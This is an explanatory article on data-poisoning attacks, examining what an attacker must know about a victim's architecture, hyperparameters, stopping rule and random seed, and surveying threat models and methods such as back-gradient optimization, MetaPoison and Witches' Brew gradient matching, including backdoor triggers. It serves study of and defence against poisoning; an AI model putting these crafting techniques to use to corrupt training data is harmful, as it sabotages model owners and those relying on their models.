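# What a data-poisoning attacker must know about the victim's training algorithm, stopping rule and randomness

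## How poisoned data acts through a training run

In a data-poisoning attack, someone tampers with data that another party, the victim, will use to train a model. The attacker might put doctored images on websites that a dataset collector scrapes, or submit false records to a shared database. Since the victim runs the training, the attacker has to choose the bad data by predicting how it will affect a long training run.

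*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of published attacks, cites a survey in which 28 organizations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. It also found that the reported success of attacks often depends on particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of network and training protocol. An attack that works against one training run can fail against another on the same data, and the attacker usually can't choose the run.

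### What happens in a training run

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and returns a label such as "otter". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the model's outputs fit the training data. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly finds the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves the weights that way. The learning rate sets the size of each move.

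Training begins with initialization, in which the victim's software normally draws the weights' starting values at random. The software then shuffles the dataset, splits it into mini-batches of perhaps a few hundred examples, and takes one step per mini-batch. A full pass through the data is called an epoch, and the software reshuffles the data for each one. Training for 90 epochs on the 1.28 million images of the ImageNet dataset, in batches of 256, takes 450,000 steps, according to *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

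Data augmentation and dropout, both commonly used, also add randomness. Augmentation crops, shifts or flips each image a little differently every time it comes up, so a poison image rarely reaches the model in the exact form the attacker gave it. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Lecture notes from Duke University describe it as an attempt to simulate an ensemble of networks with a single one.

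Some victims stop training after a number of epochs fixed in advance. Others measure the error on a held-out validation set after each epoch and stop once it has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, a rule that Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* calls a patience criterion. The stopping rule also covers which saved version of the model the victim keeps, not necessarily the last one.

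All the deliberate choices together make up the training recipe: the architecture (how the network's units connect), the loss, the optimizer (the exact update rule), the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as learning rate and batch size), the augmentation and the stopping rule. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and so fixes the initial weights, the batch order, the augmentation draws and the dropout masks. In symbols, the trained weights are

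$$\theta = A(D, P;\, h, T, r),$$

where $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the poisons, $h$ the settings of the recipe, $T$ the step at which training stops and $r$ the random choices. $T$ isn't always a setting. Under a patience rule it comes out of the run itself, and so depends on everything else in the brackets, poisons included.

$A$ is just one small operation repeated many times. With $a$ for the learning rate and $g_t$ for the average gradient over the mini-batch at step $t$,

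$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - a\, g_t(\theta_t).$$

This is the only door a poison has into an ordinary run. On the steps whose mini-batch contains the poison, it adds one term to the average, and the size and direction of that term depend on where the weights happen to be at that moment. (It can also affect the stopping time or the choice of saved model, but only through what those steps did to the weights, unless the poison sits in the validation set.)

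### What the attacker can touch

The attacker supplies $P$. The poison budget is the number or share of examples the attacker may add or alter. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard adding examples as more realistic, because altering existing ones suggests that the attacker has already broken into the victim's database. The exception they note is that a data owner may alter data before releasing it to make it useless for training. A real budget can be a small share of the dataset and still include many examples. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. For a dataset of 400 million images, that share is 40,000 images.

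The victim controls everything else. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes the typical case as a victim with well-tested in-house code and an external dataset too large to check by hand. Some attackers have more access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists control of source code, including the random-number generator, as a capability separate from control of training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, covers the case where the victim outsources all training to an untrusted contractor. A malicious contractor sets $h$, $T$ and $r$ directly, so it has very little left to predict.

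NIST and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* distinguish an attacker's goal, capability (what the attacker can change) and knowledge. The last two are easy to confuse. One attacker might learn the victim's random seed from a public code repository without being able to change it, while another might control a tenth of the dataset but know nothing about the network. Attackers who know all, part or none of the training recipe are usually called white-box, gray-box and black-box respectively, though papers define these categories differently.

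In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's prediction on one chosen input without altering that input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. An attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe makes slight changes to a few training images. The images pass a human check and the scanner does well on validation data, so the victim sees nothing wrong before the bag arrives. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, which the victim can usually see in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker must also get the trigger into the input later.

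Success at these goals is measured in different ways, all called the attack success rate. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a study of targeted poisoning, reports the share of attempts in which the newly trained victim gives the target exactly the label the attacker wanted. For backdoors, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* adds the trigger to every test image outside the attacker's chosen class and reports the share that the model then puts in that class. A 60% rate can therefore mean that the attack worked on six in ten victims, or that it works on six in ten triggered images shown to one victim. Only the first rate directly reflects the randomness of training.

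How much the attacker has to know also depends on the labels. With mislabeled poisons, the attacker controls the label as well as the input. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker without constraints could insert the target image with the wrong label. That takes almost no knowledge of the recipe, since nearly any run that fits its training data will also fit the false label if it goes on long enough. Dive into Deep Learning reports that networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples first and mislabeled ones later. Clean-label poisons keep labels that look right to a human. They suit cases where someone else does the labeling, as when antivirus software labels the files that people submit to a malware database. Without a false label, the attacker needs the altered inputs to push the weights in a useful direction during training, and to predict that push, the attacker has to predict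 something about the weights.

### The order of moves

Lu, Kamath and Yu describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. In their main version, the attacker leads by committing to $P$, and the victim follows by training on the resulting data. They also study the reverse order and find that who moves first significantly affects the results.

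With random training there is a third move, and it belongs to nobody. The victim may have settled on $h$ months ago, but the software usually draws $r$ when the run starts, after the poisons are in place. Even an attacker who knows the whole recipe therefore faces a gamble, with odds

$$\Pr_{r}\big[\,A(D, P;\, h, T, r)\ \text{behaves as the attacker wants}\,\big].$$

Huang and colleagues frame their attack in much this way, as an expected value over initializations and the random paths that training can take. Not knowing $r$ hurts an attacker less than not knowing $h$. An attacker who knows the recipe can rerun it with a hundred seeds and choose poisons that work for most of them. If the attacker has the architecture wrong, these experiments won't reveal the mistake.

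Learning theorists call the learner's randomness public if the attacker sees the random bits before choosing the poisons, and private otherwise. Some work on guarantees assumes the attacker knows far more than a typical attacker would, because a guarantee should hold in the worst case. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lets the attacker know the initialization and the data ordering, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) adds the value of every weight at every step. By contrast, the attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper on backdoors, alters a public dataset without knowing the victim's architecture, optimizer, initialization or training procedure.

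### A model with one number

A toy case shows how much can hang on $T$ and $r$ even when the attacker knows the data perfectly. Let the model be a single number $w$, and let the loss be half the average squared distance from $w$ to the data points. There are 99 clean points at 0, and the attacker adds one poison at 100. The best fit is the mean, $m = 1$. The gradient at $w$ is $w - m$, so each step closes a fixed fraction $a$ of the gap between $w$ and $m$, and after $t$ steps

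$$w_t = m + (w_0 - m)(1 - a)^t.$$

Suppose $a = 0.1$ and the attacker needs $w$ above 0.8.

| Steps | $w$ from $w_0 = 0$ | $w$ from $w_0 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

When $w$ starts at 0, the attack first succeeds at step 16. If the victim stops at step 15, $w$ is only 0.794 and the same poison fails. When $w$ starts at −1, the attack is still well short of success after 16 steps and first succeeds at step 22, with $w$ just over 0.8.

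Suppose the victim draws $w_0$ uniformly from between −1 and 1 after the attacker has committed to the poison. The poison then succeeds in 29% of runs that last 10 steps, 54% of runs that last 16, and every run of 22 or more. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes convergence as the point where "additional training won't improve the model". If the attacker could count on the victim to train that far, the outcome would depend only on the data, not on $w_0$ or the exact stopping time.

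A stronger poison also lets the attacker succeed with less knowledge of the training run. A point at 200 moves the mean to 2, and $w$ then passes 0.8 after 5 steps if it starts at 0 and after 9 if it starts at −1. But a point at 200 is easier to spot, and real attackers have to limit how noticeable their changes are. Geiping and colleagues usually let their attacker alter less than 1% of the training images, and each pixel only slightly.

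Mini-batches introduce a different kind of randomness. Suppose the 100 points are split into ten random batches of ten, and training runs for one epoch from $w_0 = 0$. The batch that holds the poison has a mean of 10 and lifts $w$ from 0 to 1, and every later batch multiplies $w$ by 0.9. So $w$ ends above 0.8 only if the poison lands in one of the last three batches, a 3 in 10 chance, although the average over all orders is the same 0.65 as before. More epochs don't remove this effect. After many epochs $w$ averages 1, but it ends near 0.74 on average if the poison came in the first batch of the final epoch and near 1.35 if it came in the last. Dive into Deep Learning derives the general result that, at a constant learning rate, mini-batch training on noisy data keeps jittering around the minimum. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches shrinks the jitter, and for small steps,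 doubling the batch size has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

### Why a deep network can keep a trace of its start

In the toy problem, the loss is convex, so every run moves toward the same minimum and the influence of $w_0$ fades as $(1-a)^t$. When a loss has two minima, the starting point can determine which one a run reaches. For example, if the slope at $w$ is $w^3 - w$, the minima are at −1 and 1. With small steps, a run that starts at 0.01 converges to 1 and a run that starts at −0.01 converges to −1, and further training only moves each run closer to its own minimum.

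The loss of a deep network has many low regions, and small differences early in training can determine which one the network reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image network during training, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both to the end with identical batches and augmentation. At the very start of training, changing a single weight sent the copies to different minima, as judged by whether the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not place them in the same minimum. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, though they allow that a better matching method might have succeeded. Networks that started from already trained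 weights were usually much less sensitive to these changes.

None of those networks was trained on poisoned data, and two networks in different minima may well classify the attacker's bag the same way. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) offers more relevant evidence. Its attack was less effective, and its results varied widely from run to run, when the attacker did not know the victim's initial weights.

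The toy is also easy to attack because a poison at 100 pulls $w$ upward with almost the same force wherever $w$ is between −1 and 1. In a deep network, a poison's pull can change direction as the weights move. Geiping and colleagues would ideally make their poisons imitate the gradient of the mislabeled target at every set of weights the victim passes through. They call this infeasible, so they instead match the gradient's direction at the weights of one network they trained themselves. Such a stand-in for the victim's model is called a surrogate, and an attack transfers if poisons made on the surrogate also work on a victim trained differently.

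Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate network overfit to its weights at that epoch and did not transfer to freshly initialized networks. They therefore crafted the poisons on 24 surrogates at once, each at a different stage of training, and restarted each surrogate from new random weights when it finished training. Geiping and colleagues put the computation required at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training, which they argue is prohibitive for a dataset the size of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Huang and colleagues report about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons.

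## What published threat models grant the attacker and what they withhold

Huang and colleagues needed so many surrogates partly because their attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights. Researchers set out assumptions like this in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. A success rate is hard to interpret without one, but threat models are vague about much of the training run.

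### The four-item list

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, use a list from earlier work on the security of machine learning. It has four things an attacker might know:

- the training data, $D$
- the feature set, $X$, meaning the properties of each example that the model receives, such as the permissions a phone app requests
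- the learning algorithm, $M$, along with the objective it minimizes
- the trained parameters, $w$

In the threat model of Muñoz-González and colleagues, an attacker with perfect knowledge has all of $(D, X, M, w)$. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, and use it to find an upper limit on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge has to replace some of these items with stand-ins, which are marked with a hat. An attacker with surrogate data has $(\hat D, X, M, \hat w)$ and knows the algorithm, but must collect similar data and train on that. An attacker with a surrogate learner has $(D, X, \hat M, \hat w)$, which fits a victim who trains on a public dataset with an undisclosed algorithm.

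The last item, knowledge of $w$, is odd for poisoning. The same framework also covers evasion attacks, which alter an input after the victim has trained the model, when $w$ already exists. A poisoner acts before the victim trains, so knowing $w$ would mean knowing how the run will turn out. The main exception is fine-tuning, where the victim starts from weights that someone else has already trained and perhaps published. Knowing those starting weights is a useful advantage, but it isn't the same as knowing the final weights.

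The list has no separate entry for augmentation, the stopping rule or the random seed. In the notation $A(D, P;\, h, T, r)$ from the previous section, $M$ and its objective cover some of $h$, and nothing covers $T$ or $r$. The way Muñoz-González and colleagues write the attacker's problem helps to explain this. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{P}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat D \cup P,\, w).$$

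The attacker picks poisons that make the model perform as badly as possible on held-out data $D_{\text{val}}$, assuming the victim's final weights minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. The formula leaves out when training stops and which random seed it uses. This doesn't matter for the one-number model of the previous section, but for a deep network, many sets of weights can minimize $\mathcal{L}$, and the formula doesn't determine which of them the victim will get.

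Muñoz-González and colleagues note that even a convex objective can have several solutions, so the attacker has to work with the particular one that training found. Their attack also retraces the whole sequence of weight updates backwards from the end of training. That sequence depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which is on the four-item list.

### FAIL

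Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, complained that researchers were using the same labels for different attackers. One "black-box" attacker in the literature knew every feature the model used, while another had only the raw data. They also thought the labels too coarse for real systems. A commercial malware detector might combine a public architecture with private data, and a mixture of public and secret features. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions instead:

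- **F**eatures: which features the attacker can read
- **A**lgorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to craft the poisons, whether or not it is the victim's
- **I**nstances: which labeled training examples the attacker has
- **L**everage: which features the attacker can modify

Leverage is a capability, and the other three are kinds of knowledge. An attacker can be weak in several dimensions at once, a case that earlier tests of transfer mostly left out.

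In Suciu and colleagues' threat model, everything about the training run has to fit under the Algorithm dimension. There they ask whether the attacker knows the class of algorithm, whether the training algorithm is secret, and whether the model's parameters are secret. "Training algorithm" could be stretched to include augmentation and the stopping rule, but their tests on image classifiers vary only the architecture along this dimension, giving weaker attackers networks with fewer layers or fewer neurons.

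They also distinguish the success an attacker perceives from the attack's actual success. In one evasion test on images of handwritten digits, the attacker's network had one fewer hidden layer than the victim's. The attack fooled the attacker's own network 99% of the time and the victim's 10% of the time, but an attacker who can't query the victim can measure only the first rate.

Their own poisoning attack shows what the four letters can miss. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Suciu and colleagues first trained a network on clean images. They then kept updating it with batches that contained a fixed share of poisons, until the attack appeared to have worked or the poisons ran out. They tried shares of 12.5%, 50% and 100% and kept the one that worked best. This attacker influences what goes into a batch and, in effect, when training ends. Suciu and colleagues do disclose that their attacker needs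 control over some of the batches, but FAIL has no dimension on which to score it. (Their malware experiment is closer to ordinary poisoning: they mixed the poisons into the dataset and trained the victim from scratch.)

For each published attack, Suciu and colleagues ask whether the threat model specifies the attacker's limits along a given dimension and whether the researchers tested the attack along that dimension. They count a missing specification as an implicit assumption. These two questions may be the most useful part of FAIL, and they apply equally well to the parts of a training run.

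### What eight papers specify

The labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" are no more consistent now than in 2018. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors, defines them only by the attacker's data and knowledge of the architecture. Its white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and has data from the same distribution, while its black-box attacker doesn't know the victim's task. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* is also called "black-box" but has the complete clean training set. Geiping and colleagues call an attacker who knows the architecture but not the training procedure "gray-box", though the same attacker could be white-box under the definitions in *The Eminence in Shadow*.

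In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture and the "training scheme". They chose this setting to measure the strongest threat, and because attacks through surrogate models suffer what they call a severe drop in performance.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study models that predict a number instead of a class. They describe their setting as limited knowledge, although the attacker knows the data, the features, the model and the objective. The attacker does not know the victim's defense, such as a filter that discards suspicious examples before or during training. By the four-item list in the 2017 paper, which two of these researchers also worked on, this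 attacker is missing almost nothing, because the list does not include defenses. Calling the attacker's knowledge limited is still reasonable, since a filter changes which data the victim learns from and so is as much a part of the training procedure as the optimizer.

Two more papers lie near opposite ends of the range. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) studies availability poisoning by an attacker who is given the victim's learning algorithm as a function from training data to model parameters. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026), a paper on backdoors, gives the attacker no access to the victim's training procedure, architecture or optimization strategy.

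The table records what each paper specifies. "Implied" means only a broader phrase, such as "training procedure", covers the item. "Unsaid" means the description of the attacker omits the item.

| Paper | Data | Architecture | Hyperparameters | Augmentation | Stopping rule | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | known | varies by test | varies by test | varies by test | unsaid | unknown |
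| Geiping and colleagues | partly known | known | implied unknown | unknown | implied unknown | unknown |
| Engstrom and colleagues | known | implied known | implied known | implied known | implied known | ambiguous |
| Xu and colleagues | known | known | implied known | implied known | implied known | unsaid |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | known | known | objective only | unsaid | unsaid | unsaid |
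| *Diversity Matters* | known | unknown | unknown | implied unknown | implied unknown | unknown |
| Wang and colleagues | known | unknown | unknown | implied unknown | implied unknown | implied unknown |
| Feng and colleagues, white-box case | distribution known | known | unsaid | unsaid | unsaid | unsaid |

None of the eight descriptions of the attacker names the stopping rule, and none mentions dropout. Only Geiping and colleagues' description mentions augmentation by name. Three descriptions mention initialization, and two of those also mention batch order.

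Several of the "implied" entries rest on generous readings. Xu and colleagues later use "training schemes" to mean the choice between training from scratch and fine-tuning a pretrained network. If the phrase means only that in their threat model, their white-box attacker might not know the learning rate. They probably meant more, since they wanted the strongest threat, but a reader can't tell whether "training scheme" includes the exact epoch at which the victim stops training.

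Notation is probably one reason some threat models omit the stopping rule. Huang et al., Geiping et al., Xu et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. all write the victim's model as a minimizer of the training loss, much as Muñoz-González et al. did in 2017. Engstrom et al. instead define the result of training as the optimizer's state after $T$ updates, so anyone who uses their formula must specify $T$.

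How much the omission matters depends on the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mostly attack ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its loss has a single minimum, so a victim who minimizes it fully gets the same weights from any seed. They also attack deep networks, where the omission could matter.

Wang and colleagues avoid the question in another way, by assuming that the victim ends up with a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that assigns every label its correct probability given the poisoned data. Such a classifier has the same outputs whatever recipe produced it, so the attacker doesn't need to know the recipe. They argue that a large enough network can approximate the optimal classifier as closely as desired. But being able to represent that classifier doesn't guarantee that a given training run will reach it before the victim stops, or at all. They acknowledge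 the assumption as a limitation and test departures from it.

### Stated ignorance and tested ignorance

Researchers who evaluate a poisoning attack train both the surrogate model used to craft the poisons and the victim model. The easiest way to do this is to use the same training code for both. The surrogate's training recipe then matches the victim's exactly, even though, under the stated threat model, the attacker doesn't know that recipe.

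Wang and colleagues' main experiments come close to this. They design their triggers using a stand-in classifier. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, both the stand-in and the victim are ResNet-18, a common image network. On handwritten digits, both are a simple convolutional network, and on a fourth dataset they are a small and a large version of the same architecture. The victim's training procedure is also the same for every attack in the comparison. An attacker with no information about the victim might well choose ResNet-18 because it is so common, but these experiments don't test what happens when the guess is wrong.

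On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues replaced the attacker's stand-in for the victim's network with smaller networks, from 1.2 million parameters down to 262,000. The backdoor still worked on more than 99% of triggered images. When the victim then applied a defense that retrains part of the network on clean images, the rate was 78.68% with the largest of these stand-ins and 12.87% with the smallest. A poor stand-in therefore hardly reduced the attack's success until the victim applied the defense. But the experiment varied only the attacker's network, so it gives little evidence about a victim with an unusual learning rate or an early stop.

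Huang and colleagues report that, outside one set of robustness tests, their victims had the same architecture and hyperparameters as their surrogates, with augmentation switched off for both. But the surrogates covered at most the first 24 epochs of training, while the victims trained for 200. The robustness tests changed the settings and the architecture.

They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on data the customer uploads and hides the architecture and training settings. The customer chooses only a budget for training time and how fast the finished model should run. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of attempts, averaged over 20 trained models. Geiping and colleagues attacked the same service with a poisoned ImageNet. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in its top five in all of them. These samples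 are small, but the researchers didn't know the training recipe, so they couldn't have matched the attack to it even by accident.

An attack can also rely on a good guess about something its threat model treats as unknown. In Geiping and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's augmentation, yet they apply random shifts, crops and horizontal flips to every poison while crafting it. Their attacker doesn't know which crop the victim will draw on a given step, but does assume that the victim crops. That assumption is realistic, since anyone can look up common practice, but it makes this attacker better informed than one who has no idea whether the victim augments at all.

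Researchers sometimes grant the attacker more knowledge than their experiments use. Taken literally, Engstrom and colleagues' function from training data to model parameters includes the random seed, because the same data would otherwise give different parameters each time. But the attack in their experiment did not rely on a particular seed, because they trained a new model from a random initialization, on reshuffled data, at every step of crafting, and measured the damage on those models.

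The researchers chose a victim that suited the attack. They altered the network and training setup so that small changes in the data had smoother effects, which gave them useful gradients through an entire training run. Poisoning 2.5% of the images cut this victim's accuracy from about 92% to 78%. Since a real attacker can't choose the victim's algorithm, they also trained a standard network on data containing the same poisons, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This second result is more relevant to real attacks, although the standard network still resembles the one the poisons were made for.

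Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker doesn't know the seed either. They ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on 100 images of planes, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight victims from different initial weights for every combination. The average success rate was 78.94%. All eight victims gave the attacker's label in 58.67% of the 900 combinations, but fewer than 40% of the victims did so in 17.44% of combinations. White-box knowledge in this experiment therefore gave the attacker good odds overall but poor odds for some images. An attacker with the complete recipe and the seed could have reproduced the victim's exact run and seen the outcome in advance.

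Some attacks described as needing no knowledge of the victim's training recipe do in fact use none. In *Diversity Matters* the attacker uses a publicly available pretrained network to sort the clean images into groups, then poisons the most central image in each group. The attacker never trains a surrogate for the victim's task, so there is no surrogate recipe to match to the victim's. The attack averaged a 96.30% success rate over six combinations of dataset and trigger, with only 20 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. However, it uses mislabeled poisons, which already need little knowledge of the recipe, so the result doesn't carry over to clean-label attacks. An attack that uses no information about the recipe could also still fail against some recipes. Only testing on a variety of victims can reveal such failures, and the researchers did test several architectures.

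Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the victim's defense, and they also test their attack under that condition. They craft the poisons against an undefended regression model, then evaluate them on victims that use different defenses. The poisons got past existing defenses, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. They say this assumption lets researchers test whether an attack works for that procedure. This is a reason of convenience, unlike Xu and colleagues' aim of measuring the strongest possible threat.

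Fendley and colleagues' framework would not make it easy to spot the assumption that the attacker fully knows the training procedure. They classify attacks by six measures of performance and by four choices the attacker makes: which data to poison, what trigger to use, what behavior to cause and how to deploy the attack. The attacker's knowledge is not a main heading, and the remark about training procedures appears under deployment. There they distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains with its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the procedure and hands over a finished model. An attack that assumes full knowledge of the procedure still counts as data poisoning, because the attacker can't change the procedure.

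## Knowledge of the architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters

How much an attacker needs to know about these settings depends on how the attacker makes the poisons. Calculating exactly how a poison changes the victim's final weights requires almost every training setting. Most attacks on deep networks approximate this calculation, and the approximation determines which settings the attacker doesn't need to know.

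### Where the recipe enters the attacker's problem

A targeted attacker wants the trained model to give one input a chosen wrong label. Let the adversarial loss, $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$, measure how far a model with weights $\theta$ is from doing so. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = A(D, P;\, h, T, r).$$

This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's optimization contains the victim's. The recipe appears only in the inner level, the victim's training. An availability attacker solves the same kind of problem but aims for high loss on held-out data.

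To improve a poison little by little, the attacker needs to know how $L_{\text{adv}}$ changes as the poison changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{dP} = \left(\frac{d\theta}{dP}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Anyone with a trained model can compute $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$. The hard part is $d\theta/dP$, the shift in the victim's final weights when a poison changes slightly. For gradient descent with learning rate $a$, differentiating the update rule gives

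$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dP} = (I - aH_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dP} - a\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial P},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss at step $t$. The last term is the poison's fresh push on the weights at this step. The term before it carries earlier pushes forward, and the curvature of the loss shrinks, stretches or turns them on the way. The architecture determines $g_t$ and $H_t$, the learning rate multiplies both, and the batch order determines the steps at which the poison pushes at all.

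In the one-number model from the first section, $H_t$ is 1, and moving the poison by one unit changes $w$ after $T$ steps by $(1-(1-a)^T)/100$, where $a$ is the learning rate. After ten steps, the change is 0.0065 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0040 with a rate of 0.05. After a few hundred steps, it is 0.01 with either rate. An attacker who assumes the wrong learning rate will misjudge the size of the effect in a short run, but not its direction. In a deep network, the attacker may get the direction wrong too, because $H_t$ changes during training.

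If training ends exactly at a minimum, the attacker can ignore the path training took to get there. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and differentiating that condition gives $d\theta/dP = -H^{-1}\,\partial g/\partial P$, with $H$ and $g$ taken at the minimum. This formula doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that earlier attacks on convex models used it. But for a model with $p$ weights, computing it takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$, and the victim's training has to reach the minimum quite precisely. Neural networks usually have too many weights for this computation, and their training usually doesn't get close enough to a minimum.

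### Differentiating through a whole run

Back-gradient optimization, Muñoz-González and colleagues' 2017 attack, instead trains a model for $T$ steps and then works backwards through them, adding up each step's contribution to $d\theta/dP$. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the attack recovers them by running the updates in reverse. The calculation uses the architecture, loss and learning rate directly. The attacker chooses $T$. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a small neural network and 80 to 100 for linear classifiers, which was enough for stable gradients.

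Reversing an update isn't always possible. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the weights being recovered, and the 2017 algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible, but Engstrom and colleagues say that even simple mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is not.

The 2017 attack raised the error of linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%, when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim and controlled 15% of the training data. Poisoned examples made to attack one linear classifier did about as much damage to another. They did less damage to the neural network, and examples made to attack the network transferred poorly to the linear classifiers.

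The attack barely worked on a larger digit classifier, a neural network with more than 450,000 weights. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images hardly changed its error, while the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons made for the linear classifier had no effect on the network, and poisons made for the network were no better than random mislabeling against the linear classifier. Muñoz-González and colleagues took these results as a preliminary sign that deep networks resist poisoning better than other models.

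Engstrom and colleagues' metagradient algorithm (2025) makes the calculation exact and practical for much larger runs. It saves the training state at a few points and reruns training between them when it needs the states it did not save. The rerun must match the original run, so the algorithm fixes the data order and every other random choice.

The exact gradient through a standard training run was often infinite and generally no use for improving the data, so Engstrom and colleagues smoothed their victim's training setup. They replaced max pooling with average pooling, which summarizes each image region by its average value instead of its largest. They also moved the batch normalization layers, which rescale a layer's outputs, and divided the last layer's output by ten. Network width and batch size also mattered.

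The attacker in their poisoning experiment could alter labels as well as images, so this was not a clean-label attack. The best earlier attack, under the same limits on pixel values, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Their attack lowered the smoothed victim's accuracy by about 14 points and the ordinary victim's by about 10, so the poisons kept about 70% of their effect on the ordinary victim. That is a good result for an attack that relies on so many details of the run, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen with an unfamiliar architecture or a very different learning rate.

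### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison follows the victim's training for only $K = 2$ steps at a time. Starting from a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$, it computes

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - a\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - a\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),$$

with the poisons mixed into the training data, and then changes the poisons to lower $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$. It repeats this from many starting weights, taken from surrogates at different stages of training. The attacker still has to choose an architecture and a learning rate, but no longer needs to reproduce a particular run from start to finish.

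In the one-number model, two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 capture only 19% of the poison's eventual effect but get its direction right. Huang and colleagues found that two steps were also enough in practice. One step produced weak poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. They estimate that following the whole run would have taken about 100,000 steps. They argue that looking only a few steps ahead even has an advantage, because an exact gradient for one run overfits to that run's random choices, and the attacker doesn't know which run the victim will have.

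The surrogates' adversarial loss was a poor guide to the attack's success. In one test, the average loss fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 rounds of crafting and then leveled off, still too high for the surrogates to misclassify the target. Yet the poisons kept getting better at fooling fully trained victims for up to 200 rounds. To check whether the poisons are good enough, an attacker therefore has to train test victims from start to finish, which requires guessing the rest of the victim's training recipe.

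### Matching a direction

Geiping and colleagues' Witches' Brew doesn't simulate any training steps. It takes one trained network with weights $\theta$ and alters the poisons to reduce

$$B(P, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) \big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\| \; \big\|\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)\big\|},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on poison $i$ with its correct-looking label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients: the one that would teach the network the attacker's label and the one that the poisons produce. When $B$ is 0 they point the same way, so a victim who takes a step to fit the poisons also takes a step toward the attacker's goal.

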